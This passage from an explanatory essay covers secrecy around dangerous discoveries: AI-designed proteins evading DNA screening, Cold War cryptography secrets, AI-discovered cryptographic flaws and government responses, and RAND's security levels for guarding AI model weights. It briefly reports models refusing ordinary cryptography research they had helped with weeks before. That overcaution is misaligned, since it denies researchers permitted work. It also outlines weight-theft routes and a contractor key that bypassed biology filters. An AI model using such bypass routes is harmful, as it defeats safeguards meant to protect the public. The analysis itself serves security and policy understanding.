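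Publishing the calculations let outside biologists check them for errors, whereas few people could check the Los Alamos physicists' calculations of whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But publication also risked revealing mirror bacteria to people who want to cause as much harm as possible, and who may be able to make them once the technology improves. The scientists were betting that early agreement not to develop the technology would matter more than keeping the idea secret.

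Researchers disagree about whether a ban is needed yet, partly because mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may make good medicines. But the warning has already affected policy. The American rules of July 2026 bar federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though a private laboratory or another country could still try to make them.

### Tiered access to dangerous data

Researchers sometimes need to publish a warning but withhold part of the evidence. In October 2025, Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann and colleagues described such a case in the *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They had asked whether AI could help someone get dangerous DNA past suppliers' checks.

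Those checks largely compare an order with known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence in ways that may leave its function much the same. Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, without making any of them, and many of the variants got through the four screening programs they tested. The team told the programs' developers privately and worked with them on improvements, after which the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

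The team published the general finding but withheld some of the data and code, which could have helped someone defeat the checks. It gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Switzerland. The organisation divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is and sets stricter requirements for the more dangerous tiers. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and approved applicants must agree to conditions on use before they receive the material. The organisation can release material more widely if it stops being dangerous. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running.

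This solved the problem that Berns described, because an organisation had agreed before the paper came out to distribute the details. Distribution was also easier than it would have been for the flu papers, because the people who most needed the data were developers of screening software and other specialists, a much smaller group than everyone who monitors bird flu. Other readers could learn from the published paper that suppliers needed to update their checks.

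Tiered access still depends on approved users not sharing the material. It also can't stop independent rediscovery. The AI tools in the study were freely available, so a skilled person could produce similar variants without requesting access. The time gained was valuable mainly because the team used it to improve the screening programs before announcing the weakness. Suppliers that had not installed the improvements, or did not check orders at all, remained exposed. Google DeepMind has since built a prototype that hides an identifying mark in AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a further aid to suppliers, but it can only help with designs from tools that add the mark.

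## Secret discoveries in cryptography

In two well-documented cases in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, researchers kept an important discovery secret and academics later made it independently. These cases show how long it took others to repeat the work, which the members of the American biosecurity board could only guess when they tried to redact the flu papers.

### Public-key encryption

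Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could make a pair of related keys, hand out one for anyone to encrypt with, and keep the other for decrypting. Ellis could not find the mathematics to make this practical, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found it in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if others were listening.

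Cocks used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In a toy example of the slightly more general form that later became standard, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 to get 64, divides that by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, which is the private key, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real systems use products more than 600 digits long.

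GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea of paired keys and a method like Williamson's. They had no practical way to encrypt with paired keys either, but their paper prompted Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for one. In 1977 they found essentially what Cocks had found. Their version, RSA, went on to protect much of the internet. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997, and it seems to have made little use of its lead.

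### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES splits a message into blocks and scrambles each one through 16 rounds of the same operations, controlled by a secret key.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such ciphers. The attacker gets someone to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares the results. With a perfect cipher, the differences would look random. If one difference appears more often than expected by chance, it reveals a little about the key, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the rest.

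IBM's designers knew of this attack by 1974 and built DES to resist it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, already knew of it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

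Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack in 1990. Their best version needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break the full DES, so it was not a practical threat. The attack worked much better against FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT had published in 1987. IBM had used its early knowledge of the attack to protect DES users before the cipher went into service, but NTT's designers had not been warned.

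### Why one secret lasted longer

| Discovery | Made in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption with prime numbers | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | at least 16 years |

As far as anyone knows, all four secrets ended because others rediscovered them independently, not because they leaked. The difficulty of the mathematics doesn't explain why some secrets lasted longer than others, since Cocks used eighteenth-century number theory and differential cryptanalysis requires little more than patient counting.

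The number of people working on each problem is a better explanation. In the mid-1970s organisations were starting to connect their computers, and couriers could not carry keys to everyone who might want to communicate. Diffie and Hellman were working on that problem, as was Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley. By contrast, hardly anyone outside government was studying how to break modern ciphers. This attack was also hard to discover by studying DES, the cipher academics had most reason to study, because IBM had strengthened DES against it. Academic cryptography then grew quickly, with regular conferences from 1981, so much of the 16-year gap was probably due to how small the field was at first.

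The public-key case also shows how much a clear statement of a problem can help others solve it. Neither Cocks nor the group at MIT knew in advance that a solution existed, but Cocks found one within four years of Ellis describing what was needed, and the MIT group found one about a year after Diffie and Hellman described the same thing in public.

Like the scandals in Grimes's model, these are all secrets that came out, so the typical gap may be longer than those in the table.

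### The NSA and academic papers

The NSA did not welcome academic research on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that publishing such research might break arms export laws. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, including George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted them after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that open research could help other countries protect their own messages and read American ones.

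In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the committee, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the agency could only ask them to hold a paper back. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle on new ciphers, but the programmer John Gilmore put a copy on the internet.

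Even compulsory review would not have kept differential cryptanalysis secret, because Biham and Shamir worked outside the United States. It might have slowed American academics, who were also most likely to find mistakes in American ciphers.

Many cryptographers objected to the review because of a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out in 1883. He wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and soldiers talk, so the enemy may learn the design. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and invite others to break them.

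Users can't change a mathematical flaw in a cipher the way they can change a key, and anyone who studies the cipher's public design might find the flaw. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, users can't rely on the flaw staying secret and eventually have to replace the cipher. But his principle is about how to design a system, and it doesn't require someone who finds a flaw to publish it before users have time to switch.

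### Two attacks that Anthropic published

In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published two attacks that its researchers had developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had examined HAWK for two years, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography.

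The researcher who directed the work on HAWK was not a specialist in the mathematics behind it. After about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model produced an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

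The other attack was on a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, weakened from 10 rounds to 7. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it still required 2^105 chosen messages, more than anyone could obtain.

Neither result endangered a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and companies. Publication warned NIST of HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on HAWK. It also let outsiders check the AES attack, which the model had found in a week but two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to verify.

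Anthropic added that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness that did affect systems in use. AI companies had already been discussing their progress on such mathematics with the government since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article reposted by the LessWrong user interstice (2026).

### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

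In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers cannot patch them.

The companies said they had promptly told the US government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

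The public had first heard of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA urged organisations that run the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers designed these methods to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA but are not yet large enough to do so. The new methods use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that these methods lacked the weaknesses. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move the same day, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

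The secret findings were easy to confuse with a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, on a theoretical attack against some of the post-quantum methods themselves. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, independent cryptographers concluded that this attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical.

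### How serious is the threat?

In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day with the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency, it wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

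They do not strictly contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and one that is not both immediate and widespread might still be either. Three days later, the companies wrote a little more clearly that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Axios reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

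Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, agreed that there was no immediate threat. But its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His judgement is useful because he works for neither the companies nor the American government, although he published no evidence that others could check.

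### Secrecy until the fix is in place

The case for withholding the methods is stronger here than it was for the flu papers, because a remedy already exists. NIST has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, but they still have to be installed in an enormous number of computers, phones, bank systems and other machines. Publishing an attack in the meantime would help attackers more than defenders.

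How long the secret must last depends on whose systems it is meant to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. Government deadlines are much later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. American and British authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

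Ignoring leaks, the lead-time formula gives a rough idea of the odds. The sixteen-year and six-year figures below come from the historical cases, and the six-month figure is invented for a field in which several companies have similar AI models.

| Average time to rediscovery | Still secret after 7 months | Still secret after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 96% | 78% |
| 6 years | 91% | 51% |
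| 6 months | 31% | less than 0.1% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the present situation, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months. If so, the secret has a fair chance of lasting until the companies have protected themselves, but almost none of lasting until everyone else has. Rediscovery becomes more likely as AI models improve, so these odds may be optimistic.

Secrecy cannot fully protect messages that people have already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can break the encryption. Upgrading the encryption in 2027 won't protect a message that somebody recorded in 2026, so a way to break the old encryption would have to stay secret for as long as that message mattered. Digital signatures are easier to protect because a forged signature usually works only on a system that still accepts the old kind.

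Upgrading in a hurry has drawbacks too. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) warned that a rushed change would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the risk of somebody finding the attack first.

### Withholding results or stopping research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that people may need to delay disclosing a dangerous finding. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes this from slowing research. She argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her when arguing that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded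 a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies want to continue their research, so all three have a stake in the answer. The historical cases still support her, since academics caught up with both GCHQ and the NSA.

The government seems to have gone further than asking for discretion. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, described pauses, requested by the NSA, in AI research on cryptography at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency was reportedly also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a rule that it must see significant findings first. On 8 December, the NSA disputed accounts that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

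A pause has one advantage over withholding, which is that nobody can steal a discovery before it is made. Axios reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide who sees such research and when.

The pause applies only to the companies that agree to it. One of Reuters' sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese developers have kept working, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this area. It may also keep defenders from learning how far the weaknesses extend, which they need to know to decide what to replace first.

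Clearances would also be a problem because many of the companies' experts are not American. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it, much as the born-secret rule did with private citizens' ideas about nuclear weapons. Academics have similar worries about restrictions on AI models. Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, wrote in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs feared that such limits would also obstruct the engineers trying to replace the weak systems.

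Giving the NSA the first look at new findings would require some trust, because the agency also breaks codes and could use the time before publication to read other people's messages instead of helping to fix the flaw. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. Nobody outside the agency can tell, but the question is reasonable, since the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis long before the public did. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't already know, though the agency might not have told its British partners everything.

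### What the announcement gave away

Georgii Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when he noticed that their physicists had stopped publishing. Codebreakers in other countries didn't have to guess in December 2026, because the government announced that the weaknesses existed. They now know that AI has found flaws in cryptography that people use, and that a similar search might succeed.

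Anthropic's AES experiment suggests how useful it could be to know that a weakness exists. In the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find because so many experts had already studied the cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the search then began to produce new ideas. Someone who knows there is a weakness has good reason to keep a model searching after it reports failure. The July publication had already given people some reason to keep searching, but it concerned a proposed method and a weakened cipher.

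In its practical advice, the NSA listed encryption methods that operators should remove from sensitive systems. It did not say that anyone had broken them, and its rules already excluded them from those systems. Yet by 4 December outsiders were using the list to guess what the companies had found. NIST posted only one short statement, which named no algorithms. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew more alarming in the absence of official information, including fears that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks.

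Withholding reasons can also mislead people. IBM and the NSA made design choices that strengthened DES but refused to explain them, so Hellman and other critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the cipher. That suspicion may have helped keep the attack secret, but it also made people trust the NSA less. The agency could have used that trust in 2026, when it had to ask people to replace their encryption without telling them exactly why.

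The government could have revealed less by bringing its deadlines forward and mentioning only quantum computers, but people had heard that warning for years and were moving slowly. After the announcement, Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their plans. The secret probably would not have lasted until 2031, so it was reasonable to give searchers a clue in order to get defenders to start sooner.

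## Protecting AI model weights from theft

While Anthropic and OpenAI kept the flaws they had found in internet cryptography secret, they also tightened security around their most capable models. Anyone who copied one of those models could probably use it to find the same flaws, and could also use it for many other purposes.

### Why companies guard the weights

Training a model takes computing power, data and expert work, and the weights contain the result. RAND (2024) cites estimates that the computing power alone cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how the weights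 fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. Once the model is running, the thief can train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot see how it is used.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can remember it, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Most people who work with a model need only to use the file, not copy it. In this respect weights resemble plutonium or enriched uranium, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so inspectors cannot detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing.

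Meta lost control of a model's weights in 2023. In February it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody on an internet forum posted a link that let anyone download them. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they took up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had one for this to contain the leak.

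RAND counts the LLaMA incident as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and thinks there has arguably been another. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders, and neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's computers. In the lead-time formula, each extra holder shortens the time a secret is expected to last. The LLaMA leak probably did little lasting harm, since Meta let almost anyone download the next version in July 2023.

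### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection needed against it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Two-step login, regular software updates |
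| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, checks for insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even while in use, vetting of investors |
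| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who goes near them |

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, steal passwords, break the system that controls access, or get around it by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI, eavesdrop on isolated equipment, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products or recruit an employee.

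Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the state attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have prepared for them. Strength in one area also cannot make up for weakness in another, because flawless software does not help if a bribed employee copies the file.

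For this reason RAND recommends several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, for illustration, each layer stops nine out of ten attacks that reach it, and the layers fail independently. Then one attack in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. But suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker has recruited an administrator who can switch off every layer. Going from four layers to eight then hardly reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the administrator. The experts disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

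They agreed much less about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Little public evidence exists to settle this, because most such operations never come to light. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about how much protection is enough. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible because some of the equipment it required did not exist.

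### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because a model's weights are such a large file, defenders can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the building each second. If they build the limit into the hardware, even an attacker who controls all the software cannot remove it.

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, and over six years at 10 kilobytes a second. A thief willing to lose some quality could cut the time to a quarter by first compressing the weights to half a byte each, as engineers often do to cut the cost of running models.

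| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 7.6 months | 8 weeks |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

In practice a theft would take longer, because a thief who used the whole allowance would block the company's own traffic and be noticed. A thief who used a tenth of it would need ten times as long. The limit only has to delay the theft until newer models have made the weights much less valuable.

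Limiting the rate at which data can leave also limits the model's answers. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows about 2,500 tokens a second. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of customers. A service that sends out a million tokens a second needs about 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could extract the full weights in under six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a model that only a few hundred staff use needs far less capacity than a public chatbot.

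A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and it does not protect small secrets. A page describing an algorithmic insight or a flaw in a cipher is about 3 kilobytes, which would get through the tightest limit in the table in a third of a second. Rivals can still train their own models on the answers the company sends out. The limit also does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur needs to get data in, for example by slipping harmful examples into the model's training data.

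The limit also does not stop people from misusing a model where it is. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at firms that label data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the route within a day of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights, and anyone with the key could use the unfiltered model without them.

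### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The first draft of the project's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public, and who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

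The draft concentrates on work that companies must start years in advance, such as securing the specialised chips that run AI models. For SL5, these chips have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chips themselves. Existing products do not meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend partly on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and commercial products are not meant to withstand physical attack. Chip makers need years to add these protections, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

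Secure buildings also take years to construct. The draft borrows from US government rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and there are normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times.

Inside such a building, the weights would sit in what the draft calls a weight enclave, a small network within a larger one that has no connection to the outside world. Only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed could run in the enclave. Data could leave it only at a physically limited rate, and anything too big to send at that rate would have to travel on encrypted drives.

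This rule is a problem for companies that train one model in several places. If each site has to send the others an update as large as the 2-terabyte model once a day, it needs a connection of about 23 megabytes a second, which is also fast enough for a thief to copy out the whole model in a day. Couriers could carry the updates on drives instead, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under the rule.

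The draft also questions whether a private company can vet people well enough without help from the government, which has records and legal powers that companies lack. Official vetting can also fail, as it did with Klaus Fuchs, who was cleared to work on the atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. No one yet has a reliable way to detect data that a skilled attacker has doctored to corrupt a model, so the draft recommends that companies quarantine outside data and fund more research.

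The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth more for developing its successors than for serving customers. But Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI that builds its own next generation may be only one or two years away. The models that most need SL5 may therefore be built before it is available. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this likely unless something changes.

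### How secure the weights are now

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* on the record that neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

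Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is fair, because outsiders can miss defences that a company keeps secret, though they can also miss weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded, in a risk report that August, that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in 2025, or anything stronger. As Faisal recounts, it described both sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard.

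RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so the exclusion suggests that Anthropic may fall somewhat short of it. How well the companies could resist criminals and their own staff remains in dispute. Nobody, including Anthropic, claims that the companies could keep out a determined state.

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that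 they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, so the break-in revealed a weakness but also showed a normal safeguard working. No company is known to have lost its weights in any of these incidents.

The companies have made some progress towards SL4. By February 2026 Anthropic was allowing only approved programs to run on some systems and was limiting outgoing data, although it enforced the limit in its network rather than in the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how both OpenAI and Anthropic have also been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. RAND wants security teams at SL4 to have experience of dealing with such agencies, and hiring their former members is an obvious way to get it.

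Protection below SL5 is still worth having. RAND lists well-resourced terrorist groups among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a company that fully met SL3 would keep its weights from many of the people most likely to use them for mass murder. The remaining thieves would mostly be states, which have reasons to keep a stolen model away from terrorists. In Bostrom's terms, SL3 would considerably reduce the risk from "easy nukes" but do very little to prevent a dangerous race between powerful rivals. However, each state that stole a copy would have to guard it, and terrorists could try to steal whichever copy was least protected.

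AI may also be making attackers more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between finding a software flaw and confirming a working attack on it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND's experts judged what criminals could do in 2024. If a good model now lets criminals do what only states could do then, a company needs SL4 measures to get the protection that SL3 was meant to give. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, but they have to fix nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one way in.

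### Could anyone do research under these rules?

A common objection to SL5 is that it would cripple the research it protects, including research on making AI safe. Safety researchers learn about a powerful model largely by experimenting on it. They retrain it, try to trick it and test whether another model can catch it misbehaving. But anyone who can do this freely might steal the weights, or a spy might impersonate them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

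The draft standard forbids writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code must first pass testing. If each check took a day, a researcher who now changes a line and reruns an experiment ten times a day would get one run a day.

The limit on outgoing data would especially hamper interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers for every token the model reads. At two bytes per number, a full record of its activity would be 2 megabytes per token, so the record for a 1,000-token text would take more than two days to leave an enclave at 10 kilobytes a second. Researchers could analyse the data inside the enclave instead, but they would again have to wait for someone to approve their code.

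SL5 could also introduce new weaknesses. It restricts software to what the company writes itself or gets from extremely reliable suppliers, but AI researchers use many programs from other sources. A company could write replacements, but far fewer people would use them, so their flaws might go unnoticed for longer. A company that adopted SL5 would also fall behind if its rivals did not. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen accepts that isolating systems and restricting staff could slow model development.

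Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, and others involved in it have proposed separating preparation for SL5 from the decision to use it. Their plan, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for a national programme lasting two to three years. The government would help to develop secure hardware, better ways of checking software and a legal basis for screening staff. The programme would start with small secure sites that could run models but not train them. If a company discovered after training that a model was too dangerous to leave where it was, it could move the model to one of these sites. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help to run them, much as they do at the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

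Nevo and colleagues argue that having this option does not by itself slow anyone down. They also think companies will not create it on their own, because a company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals its model, and it loses ground if it spends heavily on security and its competitors do not.

The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach and has also tried to make SL5 less burdensome. Its design requires an enclave only for work that touches the weights directly. The model can write and run its own research experiments in the wider isolated network, where the rules are looser. A company that has automated much of its research might also find SL5 easier to work under, because fewer people would need access and the company would depend less on serving customers over the internet.

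These replies deal well with the claim that preparing for SL5 would hold up research, but they are less convincing about what happens when a company puts it into effect. Interpretability and much other safety work require access to the weights, so the restrictions would hinder this research most. The changeover could take up to six months, which may be longer than the company's lead over its rivals. Unless the company began the changeover before training its new model, it would also have to stop using the model or leave it under weaker protection in the meantime. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies move more gradually, first applying stronger controls to the riskiest models they use internally, such as versions without safeguards. They would then learn how much the controls disrupt their staff's work before extending them to everyone.

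At least one company has recently accepted a delay partly for the sake of security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Six weeks is long enough to close known gaps, though not to put up a shielded building or redesign a chip. The delay also gives Anthropic some time to work on those gaps before the more capable weights exist. The sacrifice seems small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Switching to SL5 would require a much bigger sacrifice, and no company has yet said it would make one while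 its competitors kept going.

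## Protecting the know-how for building AI

A company could keep its model's weights secure and still lose its lead, because the people who built the model remember how they did it. One of them could join a competitor and use that knowledge immediately, without copying any files.

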